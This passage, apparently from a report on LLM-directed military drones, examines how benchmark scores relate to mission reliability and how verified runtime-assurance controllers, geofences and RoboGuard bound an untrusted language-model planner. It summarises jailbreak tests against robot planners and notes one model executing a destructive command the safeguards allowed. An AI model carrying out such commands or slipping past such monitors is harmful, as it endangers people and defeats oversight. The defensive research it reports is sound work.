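The difference is smaller for guided missiles, which can also lock on to the wrong object or follow a decoy. Testers deal with these errors by combining live firings with many simulated ones and by restricting the conditions in which troops may use the missile. They could do the same for an agent, but an orchestrator has to interpret orders, reports and images over a whole mission, while a missile's seeker has one narrow task that lasts seconds or minutes. Testers of an agent therefore have far more conditions to cover and less reason to assume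 that the untested ones will resemble those they tried.

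## From benchmark scores to mission reliability

A benchmark score, such as 95%, is the share of attempts at a chosen set of tasks that met the scorer's conditions. Mission reliability is the probability that an agent completes a whole mission without a disqualifying error under stated conditions. An accurate benchmark score can still be a poor estimate of mission reliability.

### How a test differs from a mission

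A benchmark score depends on the mix of tasks. If an agent succeeds in 98% of missions with a working radio link and 70% of missions under jamming, it scores 95% on a test that jams one mission in ten. If the enemy jams half of all real missions, the same agent's overall success rate is 84%.

The test missions may also be shorter than the real ones. At a constant error rate, an agent that completes 95% of 20-step missions would complete 86% of 60-step missions. Conditions can matter even more than length, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's very different results on DroneServer and MissionBench showed.

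Most scores count every failure equally, whether the drone missed a strip of its lane or flew over the hospital. Some tests also let an agent retry after a failure, which changes what the score measures.

### Succeeding once or succeeding every time

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of success in all k is pᵏ. Researchers often call these measures pass@k and pass^k.

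| Attempts | 90% agent, at least one success | 90% agent, all succeed | 50% agent, at least one success | 50% agent, all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 73% | 88% | 13% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 59% | 97% | 3% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 35% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Pass@k suits a programmer who can run ten attempts, test each result and keep one that works. An operator can't discard failed search flights in the same way, because their consequences remain. Every mission needs to succeed, so of the two metrics only pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed, resembles a reliability requirement.

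Real attempts at a task are often far from independent. METR runs each agent six times per task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its average success rate would be 50%, and it would succeed in all six runs on 34% of tasks. If each run instead had an independent 50% chance of success, it would succeed in all six on only 2% of tasks.

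The two measures also differ for DroneServer's three-waypoint plan on PX4. Up to eight of the eleven model configurations flew it at least once in five attempts, but only three flew it every time. An agent that always fails a particular kind of mission can still be useful if the operator knows not to assign it those missions.

A tester can also measure pass@k by accident. Suppose an agent with a 90% success rate fails 10 missions out of 100. The tester changes the prompt, repeats only those ten and replaces the old results with the new ones. About nine will pass, so the score rises to about 99% even if the change had no effect. Ramos Silva and Burke repeated the trials affected by a server defect to check that the defect had caused the failures, which is a sound use of selective repeats. Measuring the reliability of repaired software requires repeating the missions that passed as well.

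### Perfect success with half the missions missing

Retries and missing results both affect *α³-Bench*, a benchmark of drone agents by Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026). They asked 17 models to produce drone missions as a dialogue between the agent and a simulated operator. Each mission lasts 8 to 12 turns and includes tool calls, messages to other drones and changing network conditions. The output must follow a strict JSON format.

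The benchmark's success rate leaves out missions that a model fails to generate. A model gets up to three attempts at each mission, with stricter formatting instructions after each failure, and the benchmark records a generation failure if all three attempts fail. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a success rate of 1.00 even though it failed to generate a valid mission in 48% of cases. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the same success rate, with a generation failure rate of 34%.

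Gemini therefore produced 52 valid missions for every 100 requested, and all 52 succeeded. Its success rate is 100% if the tester counts only valid missions, but 52% across all requests. The 52% figure is closer to what an operator needs to know, because a drone can't act on a command its software can't read.

Ferrag and colleagues publish the failure rates and penalise them in their overall score. They start with a weighted average of six measures, including task success, safety and communication cost. They then multiply this average by the share of attempted missions that were valid, the share of requested missions that were valid, and a factor for extra attempts. For Gemini, both shares were 0.52, so the missing missions counted twice and the overall score was 0.174. Neither 1.00 nor 0.174 estimates the chance that a requested mission succeeds.

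Even the 52% figure doesn't measure how often flights succeed. The model writes the whole mission in response to a single request, apparently including the operator's messages and the replies to the tool calls. This would explain why every model in the results table scored 1.000 for tool consistency, the share of tool calls followed by a matching reply. The test shows whether a model can write a plausible and correctly formatted mission, but not how it responds when a drone reports something unexpected, which is where many of the errors in DroneServer began.

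### The error rate that a requirement allows

A developer can also work backward from the reliability a mission needs. Suppose the commander requires 99% of the 60-step hospital searches to finish without an unrepaired error. Setting p⁶⁰ = 0.99 gives p = 0.99^(1/60), so the per-step error rate can be at most about 0.017%, or one error in 6,000 steps.

For n steps and a required reliability R, the permitted per-step error rate is 1 − R^(1/n). When R is close to 1, this is roughly (1 − R)/n.

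| Required reliability | 20 steps | 60 steps | 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53% | 0.18% | 0.018% |
| 99% | 0.050% | 0.017% | 0.0017% |
| 99.9% | 0.0050% | 0.0017% | 0.00017% |

These are rates of errors that remain after any repair. If the agent repaired nine out of ten errors and introduced no new ones, it could make an error in 0.17% of its steps and still meet the 99% requirement for 60 steps.

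Under the formula from Sinha and colleagues, a model with 99% accuracy per step can complete a 69-step task half the time. It can complete only 10 steps if it must succeed 90% of the time, and only one step if it must succeed 99% of the time.

### How many successful tests are enough

Showing that an agent meets a requirement takes a surprising number of tests. If an agent's true reliability is R, its chance of passing n independent missions in a row is Rⁿ. When this chance is below 5%, an unbroken run of successes is good evidence that the agent's reliability is higher than R. Setting Rⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

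n = ln(0.05)/ln(R)

The tester rounds the answer up. If the agent fails once, the tester can still support the same claim, but only if they set a larger total number of missions before testing began.

| Reliability to show with 95% confidence | Missions needed with no failures | Missions needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

At half an hour per mission, 299 missions take about 150 hours of flying and 2,995 take about 1,500. An agent with a true reliability of 99% has a 5% chance of completing 299 missions in a row without a failure, and one with 99.9% has a 74% chance. A developer who wants to claim 99% therefore needs an agent considerably more reliable than that to be likely to pass the test.

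Testing single steps does not reduce the amount of testing required. The agent would have to complete about 17,900 steps without an error, as many as in 299 missions, to show that its error rate is below 0.017% per step.

After a small number of tests, researchers often report a confidence interval instead. Ramos Silva and Burke use the Wilson interval. When all n trials succeed, its lower 95% limit is

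n/(n + 1.96²)

For five successes in five trials, Wilson's lower limit is 5/8.84, the 57% quoted earlier for DroneServer's missions. The formula for unbroken runs gives a similar limit, 55%. The two differ because Wilson's method is an approximation and allows for error at both ends of the interval. Five successes are weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that fails 40% of its missions would still pass all five trials about 8% of the time.

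These calculations apply to independent missions drawn from the mix the agent will face in use. If the agent flies the same hospital search successfully 299 times, the tester has good evidence about that search but much less about a search of a different town.

### How METR's horizons shrink

METR's results show how much shorter a task must be when the required success rate rises. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR fits a curve of success rate against task length to the agent's results and reads both the 50% and 80% horizons from it.

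In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% reduced the task length by a factor of about 14, compared with about three if the error rate were constant.

Both estimates are uncertain. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of 12 hours for the same model, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate an upper limit. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, but anything from no change to a 50% increase is possible.

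METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result considerably. Extrapolating the February curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a horizon of about nine seconds. That estimate is too unreliable for mission planning, but it shows that a long 50% horizon is no evidence of 99% reliability, even on tasks of a few minutes.

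METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its old tasks, and the update adds much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models including GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably with a 50% success rate. This time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

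The update also includes tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful. Deciding whether an unfamiliar vehicle is a threat also takes judgement, though of a very different kind.

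A time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long it can work unattended, so a drone mission that lasts half an hour is not necessarily a half-hour task. METR also counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Much of the hospital search is a series of short decisions, and an agent with a one-week horizon could still get one wrong.

The horizons are also based mainly on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks whose results a program can check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving. The trends were similar but the horizons differed, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. No one has published a horizon for directing drones.

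Results from real workplaces support the same conclusion. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. Naam concludes that models complete much shorter tasks in real research than extrapolating the METR chart would suggest, and that the gap is growing. The size of the gap is open to dispute because he is a commentator analysing company data, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's.

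### Adding results together

A developer who needs 299 successful missions to claim 99% reliability cannot combine results from different versions of an agent. If the old version completed 250 missions and the new version has completed 49, all without a failure, the total of 299 does not support the claim for either version. The 49 missions show only that the new version's reliability is probably above 94%.

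Results from an old version can still help estimate the new version's reliability if the two behave similarly. For example, a tester could count ten missions flown by the old version as one flown by the new version, but would need evidence to justify that ratio. Flying both versions on the same set of missions would provide some evidence. If they succeed and fail on the same missions, the old results are more relevant.

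Combining results from different environments causes the same difficulty. If an agent completes 280 missions in clear conditions and 19 under jamming, all without a failure, the jammed missions alone support a reliability of only about 85%. The combined figure of 99% holds only if jamming is as rare in real missions as it was in the tests. Ramos Silva and Burke report their ArduPilot and PX4 results separately, which shows that some configurations did much worse on one autopilot than on the other.

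Adding up results is reasonable when the model, prompt, surrounding software and test conditions stay the same, or when the tester has shown that the differences don't affect the outcome. A developer who replaces the model every few months may never fly 2,995 comparable missions.

### What simulation can add

Simulation makes large numbers of tests affordable because a developer can run many missions at once, repeat them for every new version and let drones crash without losing hardware. A simulator can also produce rare conditions on demand. If jamming affects one mission in 100, a random sample of 299 missions will contain about three jammed ones. An agent that fails 20% of jammed missions would pass all three about half the time.

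In simulation, the tester can run 1,000 jammed missions, measure the 20% failure rate and multiply it by the share of all missions that are jammed. If that share is 1%, jamming causes a failure in 0.2% of all missions. The simulator can't show how often an enemy will jam the link, so the share has to come from another source.

A simulation also can't reveal a cause of failure that its designers left out, such as a barometer heating up next to other electronics. This may be why COLA's supervisor worked in simulation but twice failed to take control of real aircraft.

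Suppose causes of failure missing from the simulator make 2% of real missions fail. An agent could pass 2,995 simulated missions in a row and still be no more than 98% reliable in real missions. To show with 95% confidence that the missing causes affect fewer than 2% of missions, the developer would need 149 real flights without a failure. Simulation can therefore reduce real flying, mostly by finding faults early and covering rare conditions, but the number of real flights limits how strong the final reliability claim can be.

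### Failures of different severity

Suppose two agents each complete 95% of their hospital searches. The first agent's failures are all unfinished lanes, which another drone can search later. The second agent flies over the hospital in 1% of its missions, or one in five of its failures. The second agent is less safe, even though both have the same success rate.

Combining safety and success in a weighted average can also hide the difference. In α³-Bench, the safety score for each mission starts at 1. It drops by 0.5 if the drone enters a no-fly zone, no matter how long it stays there, by 0.5 if it comes too close to another drone, by 0.25 if it breaks an altitude limit and by 0.25 if it nearly empties its battery. Safety makes up a fifth of the weighted average, so a mission that is perfect except for a flight through a no-fly zone still scores 0.90.

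Claude Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score for task success and an average safety score of 0.88. That average would result if drones entered a no-fly zone in 24% of the valid missions, or if they broke an altitude limit in 48% of them. Ferrag and colleagues chose the weights to reflect how critical each measure is, which is useful for comparing models, but a commander would need to see the number of violations of each kind.

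A mission requirement should therefore set a separate limit for each kind of failure. The commander might accept an unfinished lane in 5% of searches but a flight over the hospital in only 0.01%. Testing can support the first limit with 59 missions in which the drones finish every lane, but the second would take 29,956 missions with no flight over the hospital, all with the same version of the agent.

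## Bounding the model with verified controllers

Few developers could fly 29,956 missions with one version of an agent to show that its drones stay away from the hospital. They can instead have conventional software enforce that limit whatever the model commands. In this design, called runtime assurance, a simple, verified controller monitors a complex one and overrides it at a safety boundary. The developer then has to prove the reliability of a small program instead of a language model. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) makes the bold claim that any surprises remaining in a learned component will have "no impact on system safety".

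### How control passes to the backup

Suppose the model sends the second drone to a new lane by a route that crosses the hospital. A runtime assurance system treats the model as an untrusted planner, so nobody has to show that its commands are safe. Many times a second, a monitor reads the drone's position and speed and calculates whether it can still stop before the boundary around the hospital. The model's commands go through until the drone has only just enough distance left to stop. A switching rule then gives control to a backup controller, which brakes and hovers. The model can regain control once the drone is clear of the boundary.

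The backup controller can't search for a truck, but it is simple enough to verify. Engineers can prove, or show by thorough testing, that it keeps the drone within its limits under stated assumptions about factors such as wind and braking.

The monitor has to consider the drone's state as well as the command, because the same command can be harmless at one speed and dangerous at another. Checking only a command's form achieves very little. Ramos Silva and Burke cite tests of a protocol for small devices in which such a check stopped none of 138 attempts to exceed the caller's permissions.

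The switch should also work without any action from the model, because a model may report a problem and still keep flying. *α³-SecBench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) tested 23 models on written drone missions that contained attacks on the drone's sensors, communications or planning. Many of the models reliably recognised that something was wrong, but their responses were inconsistent.

### Simplex and the aviation standard

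Engineers developed this design long before language models existed. According to *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, Seto and colleagues proposed the term Simplex architecture in 1998, and Lui Sha used it for aircraft in 2001 in "Using simplicity to control complexity". Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, which Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. In 2013, researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory called the idea run time assurance.

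ASTM International turned the idea into a standard, F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covers uncrewed aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft. It calls the untrusted planner a complex function and the backup controller a recovery function, and it adds an input manager that checks sensor data before the monitor uses them.

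Nagarajan and colleagues describe two rules from a draft of the current edition. The monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. In every condition in which the complex function may operate, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developer must build it or forbid operation in that condition.

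Recovery can mean ending the flight. In one of the standard's examples, from the German Aerospace Center, this happens when a cargo drone breaches its geofence, to keep it from reaching a populated area.

The standard could help when model versions change. It lets developers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, because the safety case depends on the parts around that function. An orchestrator's developer could replace the language model every few months without showing again that the drones stay within the fence. The developer would still have to retest everything the fence does not cover, including whether the new model finds the truck.

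### Stopping before the boundary

The safe set contains every state from which the backup controller can keep the drone within its limits. A state includes speed as well as position. A drone hovering 10 metres from the hospital boundary is in the safe set, but a drone at the same place flying toward the hospital at 12 metres per second is not, because it cannot stop in time.

Let d be the distance to the boundary, v the speed toward it, a the braking rate and τ the delay before braking starts. The drone can stop in time if

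d ≥ vτ + v²/(2a)

With a delay of half a second and braking of 4 metres per second squared, the distances are as follows.

| Speed toward the boundary | Travelled before braking | Travelled while braking | Monitor must act at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 1.5 m | 1.1 m | 2.6 m |
| 6 m/s | 3 m | 4.5 m | 7.5 m |
| 12 m/s | 6 m | 18 m | 24 m |
| 18 m/s | 9 m | 40.5 m | 49.5 m |

If a monitor waited until a drone flying at 12 metres per second reached the boundary, the drone would travel 24 metres into the hospital grounds, so the monitor has to act at least 24 metres before the boundary. If the language model had to detect the danger, with the five-second delay in the earlier example, it would have to act 78 metres before the boundary. Fast conventional software therefore lets the drones search much closer to the hospital.

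The 24-metre distance is enough if the position reading is exact and the brakes work as expected. If the reading could be off by 5 metres, the monitor has to act at 29 metres. If a tailwind halves the braking rate, the drone needs 42 metres even with an exact reading.

The switching rule also needs a second distance, at which the model regains control. If control returned at 24 metres, the model could immediately send the drone back toward the hospital, and control would pass back and forth, which engineers call chattering. Waiting until the drone is 40 metres away slows the cycle, but if the model keeps choosing the same route, the cycle would continue, keeping the drone out of the hospital while its battery drained.

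### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits the drone gradually instead of switching controllers at the last moment. The designer chooses a function h of the drone's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The software then allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. In words, the drone may approach the edge, but only at a rate in proportion to the distance that remains. At the edge, where h is zero, the drone may not go any further. If h starts positive and every command satisfies the inequality, h can shrink toward zero but never becomes negative.

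In the simplest version, h is the distance d to the hospital boundary. Then dh/dt is −v, and the inequality becomes v ≤ αd. With α at one third per second, the drone may approach at 12 metres per second from 36 metres away, at 6 from 18 metres and at 3 from 9 metres. Following this limit never requires braking harder than 4 metres per second squared. The drone has to start slowing at 36 metres, whereas with full braking it could wait until 18, but it can still approach the boundary slowly. A designer can allow later braking by including the braking distance in the function, for example h = d − v²/(2a).

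If a command breaks the inequality, the software replaces it with the closest command that does not. Suppose the hospital lies 18 metres to the east and the model commands the drone to fly northeast at 12 metres per second, which is 8.5 north and 8.5 east. The software cuts the eastward speed to 6 metres per second and leaves the northward speed unchanged, so the drone keeps moving and the model may not need a new plan.

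The calculation requires an accurate model of the drone's motion and a predefined boundary. The language-model systems described below use simpler checks, and much of the difficulty is in defining the boundary.

### What DroneServer's fence stopped

Ramos Silva and Burke gave DroneServer its own fence because an autopilot's fence can be off without any warning. If DroneServer's telemetry is missing or out of date, it refuses commands to take off or fly somewhere but still accepts commands to land, hold position or return.

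No drone left the permitted zone in the 110 simulated trials described earlier, in which the order was to fly 50 kilometres north. But in 48 of these, the model declined in its reply and never sent the command, so only 62 trials tested the fence. With no failures in 62 trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 4.7%, whereas it would be about 3% if all 110 had tested the fence.

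Even the 4.7% figure should be interpreted cautiously, because all 62 trials tested the same obvious case. A program that rejects a target 50 kilometres away once will probably reject it every time, but it might still mishandle a route that connects two permitted points and crosses a corner of the hospital. Testing a few dozen different routes close to the boundary would be better than repeating the same order many more times.

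The fence also worked on a real drone. While the drone was flying in a netted cage, the server rejected a target 30 metres outside the fence, and the drone held its position and landed normally. In an unplanned case the next day, the server rejected another command in flight, and the model recovered on its next turn. Two events are too few to estimate a failure rate.

In separate safety trials, one model configuration carried out a destructive command that the safeguards permitted. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that only the fixed limits on altitude, speed and position held unconditionally.

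DroneServer's safety layer has passed many tests, but it is not a verified controller in the sense of the aviation standard, and its development shows why verification matters. The server was meant to send a drone home when its battery fell to 0.25 of a full charge. The server's software library was documented as reporting battery charge as a fraction, but on ArduPilot it returned a percentage, such as 77 instead of 0.77. Without a conversion, the reading would in practice never fall to 0.25, and the low-battery return would never trigger. Ramos Silva and Burke found the mismatch and added the conversion, with a test to keep it working. They also found four defects in the safety software that arose because the autopilot measures height from wherever the drone was last armed.

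### Rejections that end the mission

PEACE, the planner that writes a whole mission in a single call, keeps its safety checks separate from the language model. Before each movement command reaches the autopilot, a program checks it against an altitude band and a horizontal fence around the takeoff point. If the altitude is outside the band, the program changes it to the nearest permitted value. If the destination is outside the fence, the program cancels the command and reports the failure. The model may replan a limited number of times after a failure. The checks are purely geometric, so a developer can verify them without testing the model.

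Uysal and colleagues tested PEACE in simulation with 108 written instructions, eight of them unsafe. They do not report how often it succeeded, but they list safety rejections among three recurring causes of failure. In these cases, the program correctly stopped a command that would have broken a limit, but later steps depended on it, so the mission failed. The model abandoned one of DroneServer's real flights for the same reason, after the server rejected a target the drone could not safely reach.

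Runtime assurance can therefore turn dangerous errors into failed missions without stopping errors from accumulating. If the check rejected 1% of commands and every rejection ended the mission, 45% of 60-decision missions would fail, although no drone would cross the boundary. If the model found an acceptable alternative after two thirds of the rejections, 18% would fail.

Correcting a command, as PEACE does with altitude, avoids some of these failures but can create new ones. Suppose the model plans to fly over a 70-metre building at 80 metres, but the altitude limit is 60 metres. The program lowers the climb to 60 metres, and the next command sends the drone into the building. Both commands are within the altitude band and the fence. To prevent this, the designer would need to add an obstacle check or treat every changed command as a failure that requires a new plan.

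### A language model that writes the rules

A rule such as "do not harm anyone" is harder to express in numbers than an altitude band or a fence, because what it forbids depends on what is nearby. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey et al., 2025) addresses this with RoboGuard, which uses a second language model to translate general rules into specific ones.

The designer gives RoboGuard its rules in plain English and a list of the robot's possible actions. As the robot explores, it builds a map of the places and objects it has found. The second model reads the map and the rules, reasons step by step, and writes constraints such as "never go to region 3" in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. This model does not receive the user's request, so a malicious user can't use the request to make it drop a rule. Conventional software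 then checks the planner's proposed actions against the constraints. If the plan satisfies them, the robot carries it out. Otherwise RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that does.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard mainly against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safety training. They wrote 70 requests for harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit, and tried each in three simulated environments.

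| Test | Harmful plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, plain requests | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Simulation, automated jailbreak | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Simulation, attacker who can see RoboGuard's internal state | Not tested | 5.2% |
| Wheeled robot, automated jailbreak | 100% | 0% |

RoboGuard did not block any of the safe tasks it was tested on. The test on the wheeled robot used 35 harmful requests, so zero failures are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. A wheeled robot can also stop almost anywhere, whereas a drone that stops is still in the air. A jailbreak makes a planner choose harmful actions deliberately, so the results are weak evidence of how often RoboGuard would catch an unintended error, such as a route that clips the hospital.

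The software that checks plans against the constraints is proven to produce behaviour that always satisfies them. The failures in simulation occurred because the second model wrote the wrong constraints or left some out. In some tests, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning step by step, the attack success rate in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

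RoboGuard also cannot protect something that is missing from the map. In one test, the planner received an order to collide with a person. RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore because the map contained no people, and it added a constraint once the robot found someone. In the hospital search, RoboGuard would add no constraint for a row of tents that the camera software did not recognise as a clinic.

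The second language model decides what the monitor enforces, so under the aviation standard it would need the same assurance as the rest of the monitor. The design was needed because nobody can give a language model that assurance. A person could review the constraints before takeoff, but not those that RoboGuard writes during the flight.

Published flight tests of such monitors are still rare. Ramos Silva and Burke cite one other system that detects unusual situations and switches a four-rotor drone to a fallback. They found that most safety work on language-model drones had focused on the model's reasoning.

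### Which planner errors the boundary makes harmless

The claim that a verified boundary makes planner errors harmless is largely right for altitude, position and separation. However badly the model plans, a drone stays out of the airspace around a hospital if the hospital is on the map, the sensors are accurate and the braking assumptions hold. The number of steps hardly matters either. The monitor repeats its check from fresh readings and does not use the model's context, so a false note from step 20 cannot weaken the check at step 48.

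If a sensor is wrong, the protection can fail without warning. The overheated barometer described earlier would mislead both the monitor and the autopilot unless an input manager could compare its readings with those of an independent sensor, such as a laser altimeter. A missing hospital is harder to detect because the sensor readings can all be correct and the system can still pass every check.

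Many planner errors also break no physical limit. If the model writes 480 metres instead of 840, the drone searches the wrong strip inside the permitted zone. If the model picks the wrong truck, an armed drone could strike it while staying within every limit on height, speed and position. Ramos Silva and Burke write that their server can refuse an unsafe command it can characterise but "cannot guarantee the commander's intent". A geofence can't check whether a target is lawful, or whether a search has become pointless because the truck has left.

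Suppose three in ten of the 99% model's errors would break a physical limit, and the boundary stops all of those without ending the mission. The error rate per step then falls from 1% to 0.7%, and the chance of completing a 60-step search without a harmful error rises from 55% to 66%. Nobody has measured the real proportion for drones. The remaining errors may be less serious on average, because the boundary stops flights over the hospital, but the model can still choose the wrong truck.

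### Safe drones in an unsafe team

A verified controller on each drone does not guarantee that the team is safe. Suppose two drones must stay 10 metres apart, and each has a monitor that treats the other as a fixed obstacle. At 12 metres per second, each monitor starts braking 34 metres away, which allows 24 metres for stopping and 10 for separation. If the drones fly straight at each other, they need 48 metres to stop but have only 34. They collide at a closing speed of about 15 metres per second, although each controller worked as designed. Monitors that allowed for an approaching drone would have to start braking at 58 metres.

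One drone's safe behaviour can also block another's. If the third drone loses its link and hovers in the only permitted corridor between the hospital and the edge of the zone, the second drone may be unable to get home before its battery runs out. Monitors on the same drone can also conflict, for example when one calls for a climb to avoid another drone while a second monitor calls for a descent to stay below the ceiling. The aviation standard requires the safety monitor to select a single action then, but does not prescribe how to choose it. Nagarajan and colleagues call for more research on this question.

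The standard allows engineers to bound each part of a system separately and also the system as a whole. A fleet could have its own monitor that tracks every drone's position and reserves a route home for each. But that monitor depends on communication between the drones, so each drone also needs rules that work when the link is down.

### Narrower tasks and stricter rules

Supporters of runtime assurance can reply that designers choose how much to leave outside the boundary. The aviation standard already calls for them to forbid any operation that has no monitor and recovery function. Designers can apply the same principle to the mission by giving the model fewer choices and making more of those choices checkable.

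For example, software can keep the three drones apart by checking their heights, provided their altimeters agree and they fly at 50, 60 and 70 metres both while searching and on the way home. If each drone also has its own fenced lane, software can detect a command that would send it into another drone's lane. A person still judges the target, but the expiring approvals described earlier can bring part of the targeting decision within the boundary, because software can block any weapon release except at a position the person recently approved.

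If such rules raised the share of errors that the boundary stops from 30% to 80%, the 99% model would complete 89% of searches without a harmful error, up from 66%, with no improvement in the model itself. This again assumes that no rejection ended the mission.

Stricter rules also make the drones less useful. A fixed 24-metre buffer around a hospital site 200 metres square closes off another 21,000 square metres, about half the area of the site. Slowing the drones to 6 metres per second near the hospital would reduce the buffer to 7.5 metres and the lost area to about 6,200 square metres, but the search there would take twice as long. Drones confined to their own lanes can't take over from one with a low battery. A weapon that needs a recently approved position can't be used while the link is down, even against a target that the operator would have approved.

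Such rules also take over the decisions that designers wanted a language model to make. A search with fixed lanes, heights and responses would be comparatively easy to bound, but a conventional script could probably fly it. The rules do not cover deciding whether the shape under a net is the right truck, and the operator might want a model for that kind of decision.
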